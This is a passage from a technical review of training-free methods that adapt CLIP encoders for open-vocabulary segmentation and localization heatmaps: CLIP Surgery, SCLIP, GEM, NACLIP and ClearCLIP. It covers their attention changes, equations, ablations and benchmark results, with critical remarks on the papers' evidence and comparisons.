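CLIP Surgery did this on PASCAL VOC 2012 with ViT-B/16 and compared the results with two reference levels: the final class token's average cosine with labels present in the image and its average cosine with absent labels. The attention layers came closer to the level for present labels than the feed-forward networks did. The first three feed-forward networks were near the level for absent labels, and the last had an affinity of 0.123, far below that level. The paper concludes that feed-forward networks push features toward the wrong labels.

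The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. A module's affinity includes only the labels that are present, so a low value means its output is far from the right labels, not that it is close to the wrong ones. A network that lowered the similarity to all labels equally would have a low affinity without changing which label scores highest. The analysis also concerns the class token, while the modification affects the patches.

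The ablation is more direct evidence, and it suggests that removing the feed-forward networks has a small effect. The dual-path variant that scored 32.3 appears to include both attention and feed-forward outputs, so leaving out the feed-forward networks gained about two points. Feed-forward outputs alone give an inverted map, but this only shows that they are poor on their own.

### Results on five encoders

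Li and colleagues tested the full method on five CLIP encoders and four datasets, with all images resized to 224 by 224 pixels. ImageNet-S50 contains photographs from 50 classes, with one labelled class per photograph. The table gives mSC in percent before and after the change.

| Encoder | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.5 → 43.3 | −27.9 → 44.6 | −14.0 → 32.4 | −19.2 → 33.8 |
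| ResNet-101 | −23.3 → 43.2 | −23.5 → 44.1 | −9.9 → 32.2 | −17.3 → 35.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.9 → 36.7 | −24.1 → 41.2 | −17.7 → 32.9 | −21.0 → 31.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.8 → 36.5 | −19.9 → 41.6 | −16.7 → 34.3 | −23.4 → 35.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.3 → 28.3 | −24.4 → 34.9 | −20.3 → 28.1 | −27.5 → 32.5 |

The unmodified maps are all inverted on average, and the change corrects this in every case. The largest encoder, ViT-L/14, has the lowest contrast after the change on three of the four datasets. Overlap with the true outlines also rose. For ViT-B/16, mIoU went from 17.4 to 55.8 on VOC 2012, from 27.9 to 62.4 on ImageNet-S50, from 15.8 to 46.3 on PASCAL Context and from 9.7 to 35.2 on COCO. These scores are for heatmaps evaluated one label at a time.

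The figures for the modified variants in this comparison all include feature surgery, which subtracts what the similarity maps of different labels have in common. On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, the encoder changes alone give an mSC of 31.2 and an mIoU of 43.5, compared with 34.3 and 46.3 for the full method. Feature surgery alone leaves the map inverted, with an mSC of −18.2, so the attention changes are almost entirely responsible for reversing it. The modified variants in the ablation of the second path probably include feature surgery too, because the best figure there matches the full method's.

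Reversed CLIP, a much simpler correction that Li and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper, replaces each heatmap value $\tilde M_i$ with $1-\tilde M_i$. By equation (13), this changes only the sign of mSC. With ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012, reversal raises mIoU to 37.4, achieving about half of CLIP Surgery's gain over the unmodified map. On the other three datasets, it achieves between 57% and 64% of the gain. A large part of the improvement in heatmap mIoU therefore comes from correcting the map's direction, and the rest comes from a map that follows the object more closely.

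CLIP Surgery also outperformed the gradient-based methods in the comparison, though by very different margins. With ResNet-50, it scored 53.9 mIoU on VOC 2012, while gScoreCAM, a method for locating the objects that CLIP responds to, scored 48.5. With ViT-B/16, gScoreCAM scored 11.3 and the strongest gradient-based method scored 31.7.

For segmentation, where all labels compete at every patch, Li and colleagues used larger images of 512 by 512 pixels. They ran MaskCLIP in the same settings, without its refinements.

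| Method | PASCAL Context | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCLIP | 22.4 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| CLIP Surgery | 29.3 | 21.9 | 31.4 |

In CLIP Surgery's ablation, the encoder changes alone score 27.5 on PASCAL Context, and adding feature surgery raises the score to 29.3, so the headline segmentation figure for that dataset appears to include feature surgery too. Even the lower score is five points above MaskCLIP's, which is consistent with the idea that averaging over similar patches helps. But the two methods also differ in their use of several blocks and of feed-forward networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of value-value attention.

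### Maps as prompts for another model

CLIP Surgery's heatmaps can also be used to prompt Segment Anything (SAM), a segmentation model that outlines an object when a user marks points on it. Li and colleagues replaced the user's marks with points from the heatmap. They used points scoring above 0.8 to mark the object and an equal number of the lowest-scoring points to mark the background. On PASCAL Context, SAM's outlines reached an mIoU of 40.7 with these points, compared with 5.1 when the points came from unmodified CLIP's maps.

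About 80% of the points were correct. A stricter threshold of 0.95 raised this to 83%, but mIoU fell to 37.7 because fewer points remained. Larger images helped more. At 512 pixels, 85% of the points were correct and mIoU was 44.8.

*What's in an Earth Embedding* (2026) applies the method without text. To find which parts of an image match a place, it compares the modified patch features with the output of a location encoder, a network that represents places on Earth as vectors. It uses the same six-block change and also leaves out the feed-forward networks.

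### Attention as the cause of the inversion

The strongest evidence for the diagnosis is that changing the attention weights in one block is enough to reverse the map. This does not show that value-value similarity is required, since identity attention also works in the three-patch example. Nor does it show that attention is the only cause. In their 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues kept CLIP's query-key attention and still corrected the maps by training new final projections with max pooling, guided by attention maps from DINO, a vision model trained without text. With ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012, this gave an mSC of 28.8. The patch features must therefore still have distinguished the object from the background, even though CLIP's own projection matched them with the wrong text.

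Another experiment from 2022, which replaced CLIP's image encoder with DINO, seems to count against the view that attention links the wrong patches. The attention in the last layer followed objects much better, but the similarity map still favoured the background. This result may not contradict that view, because attention maps of this kind usually show where the class token attends. The class token can attend to the right object while the patches still exchange content with the wrong patches.

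It is also unclear why the second path works as well as it does. Bousselham (2024), in *Grounding Everything*, says that how the mechanism improves the processing is an open question. Li and colleagues present the modified maps as explanations of the original CLIP, but the second path doesn't affect CLIP's score, so better localization cannot show whether the maps explain the original model.

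## The view that each patch should average over similar or nearby patches: SCLIP, GEM and NACLIP

CLIP Surgery lets each patch average over patches whose values resemble its own. Three papers from December 2023 and April 2024 extended this idea. Their methods are all designed to make each patch draw its content from other patches showing the same thing, but they find those patches in different ways. SCLIP uses patches with similar queries or similar keys. The Grounding Everything Module (GEM) compares patches by their queries, keys and values, and repeats the comparison. NACLIP uses patches with similar keys and also favours those that are close together in the image.

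The case for averaging is statistical. Suppose the patches of a dog have values $v_j=\mu+\varepsilon_j$, where $\mu$ is content that matches "dog" and $\varepsilon_j$ is independent noise with variance $s^2$. If a dog patch puts a share $w$ of its attention on patches of grass, with noise of the same kind around an average value $\mu'$, its output is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}v_j=(1-w)\,\mu+w\,\mu'+\sum_j a_{ij}\varepsilon_j,\qquad \text{noise variance}=s^2\sum_j a_{ij}^2 \tag{27}$$

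MaskCLIP puts all the weight on the patch itself, so $w=0$ and the noise variance stays at $s^2$. Attending equally to 20 dog patches cuts it to $s^2/20$. If two of the 20 patches show grass, the noise is just as low, but the output moves a tenth of the way toward "grass". Averaging therefore helps if the attention covers many patches of the same kind and few others. The real gain is probably smaller, because the earlier blocks have already mixed the patches and their noise is unlikely to be independent.

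### SCLIP: when every patch attends alike

Wang, Mei and Yuille noticed that CLIP's segmentations often contain the right labels in the wrong places, as with the flamingo and the water. They attribute this to attention weights that barely depend on which patch is attending. A patch on the bird and a patch on the water attend to mostly the same tokens, so their features carry little information about position. This isn't a problem when the model only matches whole images with captions.

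In the extreme case, where $a_{ij}=a_j$ for every patch $i$, equation (5) gives every patch the same vector. This vector summarizes the objects in the picture but not their locations, and only the residual connection distinguishes one patch from another. This explains how the right names can appear in the wrong places, but it doesn't fully explain why two labels would swap. An identical attention output cannot raise the score for "water" on the bird while raising the score for "flamingo" on the water, so a swap requires the patches to differ in their attention or in the residual connection.

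Wang and colleagues want each patch to attend most to itself and then to patches like it. For any projection $U$, which can be $Q$, $K$ or $V$, write self-self attention as

$$S(U)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{UU^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) \tag{28}$$

CLIP Surgery uses $S(V)$. SCLIP instead adds the query and key versions in each head of the last block:

$$A=S(Q)+S(K) \tag{29}$$

The values, output projection, residual connection and feed-forward network are unchanged. Because the two sets of weights are added after the softmax, a patch can get a high weight by matching in either queries or keys. Adding the scores before the softmax would multiply the two sets of weights, which would favour patches that match in both.

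Each row of $S(Q)$ and $S(K)$ sums to 1, so each row of $A$ sums to 2. The attention output is therefore twice the average of two ordinary attention outputs, while the residual connection keeps its original size. Lan and colleagues attribute part of SCLIP's success to this doubling, which does not depend on the patches SCLIP selects.

SCLIP raised the average mIoU over the eight benchmarks from 14.1 to 38.2, without mask refinement. The best earlier method in Wang and colleagues' comparison averaged 33.9. SCLIP's scores ranged from 16.1 on ADE20K to 80.4 on VOC20. Its score of 59.1 on VOC21 depends partly on how Wang and colleagues reworded the class names, since Lan and colleagues got 51.4 without the rewording.

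### GEM: any projection will do

Bousselham and colleagues kept the second path from CLIP Surgery and found that key-key and query-query attention worked about as well there as value-value attention. On PASCAL VOC, value-value attention scored 41.9 mIoU, key-key 43.9 and query-query 43.8. On PASCAL Context, all three scored between 30.5 and 31.0. Unmodified CLIP scored 10.4 on VOC and 7.7 on Context, so nearly all of the improvement came from comparing a projection with itself, regardless of which projection was used.

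GEM builds on this in several steps. Tokens with long vectors can attract attention even from tokens they don't resemble, so GEM first scales every projected token to length 1. For a projection matrix $W_u$ and tokens $x_i$,

$$p_i^{(0)}=\frac{x_iW_u}{\lVert x_iW_u\rVert} \tag{30}$$

It then replaces each of these vectors with a weighted average of all of them, and scales the result back to length 1:

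$$\tilde p_i^{(k)}=\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{p_i^{(k-1)}\cdot p_j^{(k-1)}}{\tau}\right)p_j^{(k-1)},\qquad p_i^{(k)}=\frac{\tilde p_i^{(k)}}{\lVert\tilde p_i^{(k)}\rVert} \tag{31}$$

After $K$ such iterations, a final round of attention uses the refined vectors to average the values, which carry the content that text can match. GEM does this separately for queries, keys and values and takes the mean of the three outputs:

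$$O=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{U\in\{Q,K,V\}}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{P_U^{(K)}P_U^{(K)\top}}{\tau}\right)V \tag{32}$$

where the rows of $P_U^{(K)}$ are the refined vectors for projection $U$. Because GEM takes a mean, the weights in each row sum to 1 and not to 3.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply attention focuses. After normalization the scores are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so a patch with the same direction receives $e^{1/\tau}$ times the weight of a patch at a right angle. Bousselham and colleagues have no labelled data for tuning $\tau$, so they compute it for each image from the average length of the $n$ tokens before projection:

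$$\tau=\frac{\sqrt d}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert} \tag{33}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the tokens. Tokens with larger norms give a lower temperature and sharper attention, as they would without normalization. When Bousselham and colleagues multiplied this temperature by various factors, a factor of 1 gave the best results on both VOC and Context.

GEM applies all this to the last four blocks, on a second path of the same design as CLIP Surgery's.

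### Self-self attention as clustering

Bousselham and colleagues argue that the second path works because self-self attention is a soft form of clustering. It moves each token toward the average of the tokens most like it, so tokens that start close together end up even closer.

The mathematics supports this. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2=2-2\,p_i\cdot p_j$, and therefore

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{p_i\cdot p_j}{\tau}\right)=e^{1/\tau}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2}{2\tau}\right) \tag{34}$$

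The softmax cancels the constant $e^{1/\tau}$, leaving a Gaussian weight in the distance between two tokens' vectors, with width $\sqrt\tau$. Repeatedly moving each point to a Gaussian-weighted average of the points around it is a version of mean shift, a standard clustering algorithm.

Applying equation (31) once to three unit vectors in a plane, at angles of 0°, 30° and 90°, shows the effect of the temperature.

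| Vector | Start | After one iteration, $\tau=0.1$ | After one iteration, $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 6° | 25° |
| B | 30° | 24° | 32° |
| C | 90° | 90° | 56° |

At the lower temperature, A and B move closer together and C stays in place, so the angle between B and C widens from 60° to about 65°. At the higher temperature, all three start to merge.

Bousselham and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with 20 random vectors in five dimensions, at temperatures from 0.07 to 0.18 and for 3, 10 or 30 iterations. Raising the temperature or adding iterations produced fewer and larger clusters. They conclude that scenes with many kinds of object should need fewer iterations. The benchmark results are consistent with this, although the differences are small. Two iterations worked best on PASCAL VOC, which averages 1.5 classes per image (46.2, against 45.5 with one), and one iteration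 worked best on PASCAL Context, which averages 4.8 (32.6, against 31.9 with two).

Clustering only helps with localization if the clusters are objects, and the simulation cannot show that they are, because random vectors cluster too. CLIP's projections must already put two patches of the same dog closer together than a patch of dog and a patch of grass. Bousselham and colleagues try to support this with the Lipschitz constant $C$ of each projection, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two tokens:

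$$\lVert x_1W_u-x_2W_u\rVert\le C\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \tag{35}$$

They argue that $C$ must be below 1, so that the projection pulls similar tokens together, but not so small that unrelated tokens mix. They measured an average $C$ of 0.51 for the value projections, 0.63 for the keys and 0.66 for the queries.

This part of the argument is weak because the bound is the same for every pair of tokens, so it doesn't explain why a projection should pull two dog tokens together more than a dog token and a grass token. Normalization also makes the size of $C$ irrelevant to GEM's grouping. Multiplying $W_u$ by ten would raise $C$ tenfold but leave every $p_i^{(0)}$ in equation (30) unchanged. The grouping depends on how the projection changes distances relative to one another, which a single constant does not describe.

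Their measurements on annotated VOC images are better evidence. For an object with mask $G$, let $S_{\text{in}}$ be the average cosine between two patches inside the mask, and $S_{\text{out}}$ the average between a patch inside and a patch outside, with negative cosines counted as zero. The object-background contrast is

$$\frac{S_{\text{in}}-S_{\text{out}}}{S_{\text{in}}+S_{\text{out}}} \tag{36}$$

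A second measure, text contrast, replaces one patch in each pair with the text vector for the object's name, to compare how well the text matches patches on and off the object. GEM scored higher than CLIP Surgery and unmodified CLIP on both measures. But in the paper's supplement, Bousselham and colleagues describe unmodified CLIP as similar to GEM in visual distinctiveness and much worse at matching text. Unmodified CLIP's text contrast was negative in every layer, so the background matched the object's name better than the object did. In GEM's second path, text contrast rose from layer to layer and became positive in the last few.

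So CLIP's patches already separate objects from their surroundings fairly well, and the larger change is in which text they match. Clustering can make the features of a dog's patches more similar, but it can't by itself make them match the text "dog". That match probably comes from the values that the second path averages and adds up, as MaskCLIP's weighted-sum argument would suggest.

Bousselham and colleagues also tested the clustering view directly by replacing self-self attention with k-means, which sorts points into a fixed number $k$ of clusters, and running it separately in each attention head. With the best $k$ for each dataset, this beat CLIP Surgery on all four datasets and came within 1.4 to 2.6 points of GEM. An explicit clustering algorithm can therefore do most of what GEM's attention does. However, k-means requires choosing $k$ and was much slower, processing fewer than 3 images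 per second compared with 37 for GEM.

### GEM's results

The table shows Bousselham and colleagues' figures for ViT-B/16. MetaCLIP has the same design as CLIP but was trained on a different collection of 400 million image-text pairs.

| Method | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL Context | ADE20K | OpenImages V7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 10.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 27.6 |
| MaskCLIP | 28.6 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 42.0 |
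| CLIP Surgery | 41.2 | 30.5 | 12.9 | 47.8 |
| k-means in each head, best $k$ | 44.1 | 31.0 | 14.3 | 48.3 |
| GEM | 46.2 | 32.6 | 15.7 | 50.9 |
| GEM with MetaCLIP | 46.8 | 34.5 | 17.1 | 51.9 |

Images from the first three datasets were resized to 448 pixels on the shorter side. The VOC test includes the background, but the Context test does not. The paper fixes the number of iterations at one, but the VOC figure of 46.2 matches the two-iteration run.

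Several models trained for segmentation on images and captions did better than GEM on VOC but worse on the more varied datasets. GroupViT, for instance, scored 52.3 on VOC, 22.4 on Context and 9.2 on ADE20K. PACL, which trains a decoder on top of CLIP, did better than GEM on all three, with scores of 72.3, 50.1 and 31.4.

GEM does not need labelled data to set its attention, but it needs a threshold for the background. In the VOC test, a patch counts as background if no label reaches a probability of 0.85. *GEM*, the method's code repository, recommends finding this threshold with a hyperparameter sweep, because it depends on the number of classes. The VOC score therefore depends more on tuning than the other scores do.

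OpenImages V7 has a much larger vocabulary, with 5,827 labels across the 36,702 images in its validation set. Annotators marked individual points as on or off an object instead of drawing outlines. For each label present in an image, Bousselham and colleagues rescaled the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, thresholded it at 0.5 and computed the overlap on the annotated points. GEM scored 50.9, compared with 36.5 for GroupViT and 22.5 for OVSeg. OVSeg was fine-tuned with segmentation data and had scored 94.5 on VOC. Bousselham and colleagues think fine-tuning on smaller and cleaner datasets narrows a model's vocabulary.

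This test scores only the labels present in an image, one at a time. It therefore shows that GEM can find things with unusual names, but not that it can choose correctly among nearly 6,000 labels.

GEM's maps can also label outlines that SAM draws from a grid of points. This raised the OpenImages score to 53.4, about the same as GroundingSAM's 53.3. GroundingSAM combines SAM with a detector trained on labelled boxes. With MetaCLIP, GEM and SAM together reached 55.2. They processed about one image every two seconds.

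Some of GEM's errors come from the text. Given "Human body", it highlighted a person and also the body of a car. Given "Vehicle registration plate", it highlighted the whole vehicle, and changing the prompt to "License plate" reduced the problem. Bousselham and colleagues attribute these errors to CLIP's text encoder. If they are right, changing the image encoder's attention would not fix them.

### What each part of GEM adds

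Normalization and the temperature rule together added 0.9 to 2.5 points on VOC and 0.7 to 1.6 on Context, depending on the projection. Value-value attention gained the most on VOC. Combining the three projections helped much less, scoring 45.1 on VOC compared with 44.8 for key-key attention alone. The combination is mainly useful because the best projection varies between models and datasets, and combining all three avoids having to pick one.

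The figures below are mIoU on VOC with ViT-B/16, by the block where the second path starts.

| Second path starts at | Without feed-forward networks | With feed-forward networks |
|---|---|---|
| Block 2 | 45.1 | 41.6 |
| Block 6 | 45.5 | 41.9 |
| Block 9 (GEM's default) | 45.5 | 42.1 |
| Block 11 | 43.8 | 38.8 |
| Block 12, the last | 4.8 | 26.2 |

The starting point makes almost no difference anywhere from block 2 to block 10. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that skip connections act like a moving average, in which the influence of early layers fades. But the path is a plain sum, so early layers would fade only if their outputs were smaller or had little to do with the text.

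When GEM's path covers only the last block, the score falls to 4.8, below unmodified CLIP. Yet SCLIP changes only the last block and works well. So better attention isn't enough, and what the encoder adds to the attention output must matter too. In GEM's one-block version, the residual connection adds block 12's whole input to a single attention output, which can dilute that output's effect. SCLIP doubles its attention output and keeps the feed-forward network. When GEM's path starts at block 9, it adds four attention outputs to an earlier and possibly less harmful input.

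With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, GEM scored 44.6 on VOC and 28.6 on Context, both lower than with ViT-B/16. *VideoGEM* (2025) adapts GEM to locate actions in video.

### NACLIP: attending to the neighbourhood

Hajimiri and colleagues accept SCLIP's aim but argue that its attention doesn't achieve it. SCLIP relies on each patch giving itself the highest weight, but this isn't guaranteed because SCLIP doesn't normalize queries or keys. If one patch has a much longer key than the others, the other patches can attend to it more than to themselves.

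They also object that nothing in SCLIP makes adjacent patches attend to the same places. In one of their examples, SCLIP's attention from one patch follows the object well, while attention from a nearby patch on the same object goes elsewhere. In another, SCLIP fails to group a cat's eyes with the rest of the cat because the eyes look so different from the fur.

The encoder receives its position vectors only once, before the first block, and Hajimiri and colleagues suspect that their influence has faded by the last one. Adding the position vectors again would give the later layers inputs unlike those they met in training. So they put location directly into the attention scores:

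$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{KK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}+\Omega\right),\qquad \Omega_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \tag{37}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$ on the grid, and $\sigma$ is the width of the Gaussian, set to 5 patches.

Since the Gaussian goes inside the softmax, it multiplies each weight by $e^{\Omega_{ij}}$. That factor is 2.7 for the patch itself, 1.8 for a patch five steps away, 1.1 at ten steps and close to 1 beyond that. This mild preference can't always overcome an outlier. Suppose a patch's score with itself is 4 and its score with a distant outlier is 6. The Gaussian raises the patch's own score to 5, but the outlier still gets 2.7 times as much weight. NACLIP doesn't normalize its keys either, so GEM deals with outliers more directly.

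The Gaussian does more for consistency because it gives two adjacent patches almost the same bonuses, which differ by at most about 0.12 at any position. Their attention therefore has a common component, although different keys can still make them attend differently.

Hajimiri and colleagues justify using keys instead of queries by intuition. They interpret a patch's query as the information it needs, its key as what it represents and its value as the information it provides. In this view, training shaped queries to gather information that helps describe the whole image, whereas segmentation requires knowing what each patch represents. GEM's experiments suggest that the choice matters little, since query-query and key-key attention scored within 0.2 points of each other on both datasets before normalization.

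NACLIP also removes the residual connection and the feed-forward network from the last block, so $Z=X_{\text{attn}}$ in equation (7). Hajimiri and colleagues remove the feed-forward network because they think training fitted it to image-level tasks. They argue that, with that network gone and the attention changed, the residual connection would give too much importance to the previous block's output.

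### The width of the Gaussian

A method that needs no training data should not need labelled images to set its parameters, so Hajimiri and colleagues chose the Gaussian's width by counting patches. With a width of 5, the Gaussian adds more than 0.8 to the scores of 37 patches, including the attending patch itself, which is about a fifth of the 14 by 14 grid. A width of 2 would do this for only 5 patches, and a width of 10 for 137. They judged 5 to be neither too narrow nor too broad. After choosing it, they tested widths from 1 to 10 on the benchmarks and found that performance was not strongly sensitive to the width.

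A Gaussian of width 5 is broad. With all similarity scores set to zero, so that the Gaussian alone decides where patches attend, a patch near the centre of the grid gives itself only about 0.8% of its attention, compared with 0.5% if attention were perfectly even. The patches therefore attend nearly evenly and nearly alike, yet the average mIoU rises from unmodified CLIP's 13.6 to 25.9. This result is awkward for SCLIP's diagnosis, since similar attention from every patch can't be the whole problem. Where that attention goes seems to matter more, which fits the account that a few global patches take most of the weight.

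### NACLIP's results and mask refinement

Hajimiri and colleagues resized images to a shorter side of 336 pixels, or 560 for Cityscapes, and moved a 224-by-224-pixel window across them. They report results with and without pixel-adaptive mask refinement (PAMR), which adjusts a finished segmentation to fit the colours of nearby pixels. All figures are mIoU for ViT-B/16.

| Benchmark | SCLIP | NACLIP | SCLIP, refined | NACLIP, refined |
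|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC21 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Context60 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 35.0 |
| COCO-Object | 30.5 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| VOC20 | 80.4 | 79.7 | 83.5 | 83.0 |
| Cityscapes | 32.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Context59 | 34.2 | 35.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 |
| ADE20K | 16.1 | 17.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | 22.4 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 25.7 |
| Average | 38.2 | 39.4 | 40.1 | 42.5 |

NACLIP reports the best results on seven of eight benchmarks, but only with refinement. Without it, NACLIP beats SCLIP on six, with its largest lead, 3.3 points, on Cityscapes, and is slightly behind on both versions of VOC. Refinement doubles NACLIP's average lead over SCLIP from 1.2 points to 2.4, so half of that 2.4-point lead depends on a step unrelated to CLIP's attention.

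Even without refinement, comparing NACLIP with SCLIP does not isolate the effect of neighbouring patches, because NACLIP also drops the residual connection and the feed-forward network, both of which SCLIP keeps.

The paper's comparison with GEM is less even. Hajimiri and colleagues report that NACLIP beats GEM by more than 10 points with three different encoders, but they compare refined NACLIP scores with unrefined GEM scores. For ViT-B/16, refined NACLIP averages 51.3 over VOC21 and Context59, and GEM averages 39.4. Without refinement, NACLIP averages 47.1, which reduces its lead from about 12 points to under 8. GEM's figures also come from its own paper, which used a different image size and a fixed background threshold.

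### Other ways to find the right patches

SCLIP, GEM and NACLIP all measure similarity using projections from CLIP's last few blocks. *ResCLIP* (2024) instead uses attention from CLIP's intermediate layers to modify the last layer's attention. It reports that the intermediate attention is class-specific and follows the layout of the image. If so, query-key attention becomes a problem only toward the end of the encoder.

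*CorrCLIP* uses masks from SAM and similarities from self-supervised vision models to suppress attention between patches of different classes. This directly reduces the share $w$ in equation (27). Because part of the resulting localization comes from these other models, a good score is weaker evidence of what CLIP's own features contain.

### The changes side by side

The table lists how each method computes its patch map in a twelve-block vision transformer. It includes MaskCLIP (Zhou and colleagues), which Zohra and colleagues still used as a reference configuration in 2026, and CLIP Surgery (Li and colleagues). ClearCLIP (Lan and colleagues) uses query-query attention and removes the same parts as NACLIP. $S(U)$ is the self-self attention of equation (28), and $P_U$ denotes GEM's refined vectors.

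Bousselham and colleagues say that MaskCLIP drops the last feed-forward network, but the code behind equation (17) keeps it, and the table follows the code.

| Method | Attention weights | Blocks changed | Parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_h})$ | None | None |
| MaskCLIP | $I$ | Last | Queries and keys |
| CLIP Surgery | $S(V)$ | Last six, on a second path | Feed-forward networks |
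| SCLIP | $S(Q)+S(K)$ | Last | None |
| GEM | $\frac13\sum_U\mathrm{softmax}(P_UP_U^\top/\tau)$ | Last four, on a second path | Feed-forward networks |
| NACLIP | $\mathrm{softmax}(KK^\top/\sqrt{d_h}+\Omega)$ | Last | Residual connection and feed-forward network |
| ClearCLIP | $S(Q)$ | Last | Residual connection and feed-forward network |

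## The view that a few large activations drown the local signal: ClearCLIP and outlier tokens

NACLIP changes where patches attend, but it also removes the residual connection and the feed-forward network from the last block. In ClearCLIP (July 2024), Lan and colleagues argue that the residual connection is the main problem because it brings a few very large activations into the patch outputs, which swamp the local content that attention has gathered. Other researchers blame outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with abnormally large activations that attract attention from many other tokens.

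### The last block in two parts

In equation (6), the last block adds its input, $X_{\text{res}}$, to the output of its attention layer, $X_{\text{attn}}$. Lan and colleagues compared each term with the text separately, using ViT-B/16 on COCO-Stuff.

| Features compared with text | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two parts | 4.4 |
| Residual part only | 0.01 |
| Attention output only | 11.6 |

The attention output alone scores more than twice as high as the sum, and the residual part scores almost nothing.

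A score of 0.01 is worse than random guessing, which would score about 0.3 if all 171 labels were equally common. Giving every pixel the same label would score about 0.01 if that label covered 2% of the pixels. The residual part therefore probably gives nearly every patch the same few labels, which doesn't mean it contains no local information.

The last steps of the encoder show how this can happen. Let $x_i$ be the residual part for patch $i$ and $a_i$ its attention output, and leave out the feed-forward network. Apart from dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and adding a learned offset, the final layer normalization and projection are linear, so the match with a text vector splits into separate terms:

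$$y_i\cdot t=\frac{r_i(t)+h_i(t)}{\sigma_i}+b(t) \tag{38}$$

Here $r_i(t)$ comes from $x_i$, $h_i(t)$ comes from $a_i$, and $b(t)$ comes from the learned offset and is the same for every patch. If $r_i(t)$ is large and nearly the same at every patch, it favours the same label everywhere, and the attention output is too small to change the result.

### Large values in a few channels

To look for such a shared component, Lan and colleagues compared CLIP with a DINO model of the same size. They measured how evenly the values in a feature map are spread, using the normalized entropy over all $N$ patches and $d$ channels:

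$$H(X)=-\frac{1}{\log(Nd)}\sum_{i,c}p_{ic}\log p_{ic},\qquad p_{ic}=\frac{e^{X_{ic}}}{\sum_{j,k}e^{X_{jk}}} \tag{39}$$

The entropy is near 1 when the entries have similar sizes and near 0 when a few dominate. In DINO, it barely changes from layer to layer. In CLIP, the entropy of the attention output stays near 1, but the entropy of the residual part and of the sum falls to almost 0 from the middle layers on.

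The largest entries follow the same pattern. They usually stay below 10 in DINO, but in CLIP's residual part they grow with depth and are nearly 90 times as large in the last layer as in earlier layers. The peaks are concentrated in a few channels, which are the same for most patches.

The entropy adds little evidence beyond the largest entries, because the exponential makes it depend almost entirely on them. If a map of 196 patches and 768 channels has a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere, its entropy is still about 0.9. If that entry is 20, the entropy is below 0.001.

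The entropy does, however, depend on how evenly the large values are spread across patches. If one channel had the same very large value at all 196 patches, the entropy would be $\log 196/\log(196\cdot 768)\approx 0.44$. An entropy near 0 therefore means that the dominant channels, even if most patches share them, are stronger at some patches than at others.

### What a shared channel does to a map

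Suppose a dog patch has the local content $(1,0)$ and a grass patch has $(0,1)$, where the coordinates measure the match with "dog" and "grass". The cosine between them is 0. Adding a shared coordinate of 10 to both gives $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$. The cosine is then $100/101\approx 0.99$, so the two patches look almost identical.

Text vectors can also have a component in the shared direction. Let "dog" be $(0.1,1,0)$ and "grass" be $(0.3,0,1)$. The table shows each patch's cosine similarity with the two texts.

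| Patch | "dog" | "grass" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch, with the shared coordinate | 0.20 | 0.29 | grass |
| Grass patch, with the shared coordinate | 0.10 | 0.38 | grass |
| Dog patch, shared coordinate set to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | dog |
| Grass patch, shared coordinate set to 0 | 0.00 | 0.96 | grass |

With the shared coordinate, both patches get the label "grass", only because the text vector for "grass" has a larger value in that coordinate. But the heatmap for "dog" is still brighter on the dog patch, and rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1 restores the contrast. A shared channel can therefore ruin a segmentation without inverting any heatmap. Large channels could explain the inverted heatmaps that CLIP Surgery corrects only if their strength differed between objects and their surroundings.

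These statistics also don't directly describe the features used to make the maps, because Lan and colleagues measured the activations before the final layer normalization and projection. The learned scale in that normalization could shrink the dominant channels before the features are compared with text.

Their experiment on removing channels is more direct. It keeps the rest of ClearCLIP's design and adds the residual part back without its highest-valued channels. The scores are averages over the eight benchmarks.

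| Share of residual channels removed | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1 |
| 5% | 30.2 |
| 10% | 33.5 |
| 30% | 37.4 |
| 50% | 38.0 |
| 100% | 38.1 |

Removing the top 5% of channels, about 38 of 768, recovers half of the 16 points lost to the residual part. Recovering nearly all of the rest requires removing about 30%. Normalizing the residual part, which makes all of it much smaller, also gave 38.1. This suggests that the problem is the size of the residual part relative to the attention output.

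### Scaling the attention output

Lan and colleagues tested this by multiplying the attention output by a factor $\alpha$:

$$X_{\text{sum}}=X_{\text{res}}+\alpha X_{\text{attn}} \tag{40}$$

They tried factors up to 100. Scores rose with $\alpha$ for every type of attention, and fell sharply when $\alpha$ dropped below 1.

This supports the idea that the attention output is too weak in the original sum, but it does not isolate the effect of the residual connection. The feed-forward network normalizes its input, so its output does not grow with $\alpha$. At $\alpha=100$, the residual part and the feed-forward output are both tiny compared with the attention output, and the final normalization cancels the common factor. If the feed-forward network was in place during the test, a very large $\alpha$ had almost the same effect as removing both.

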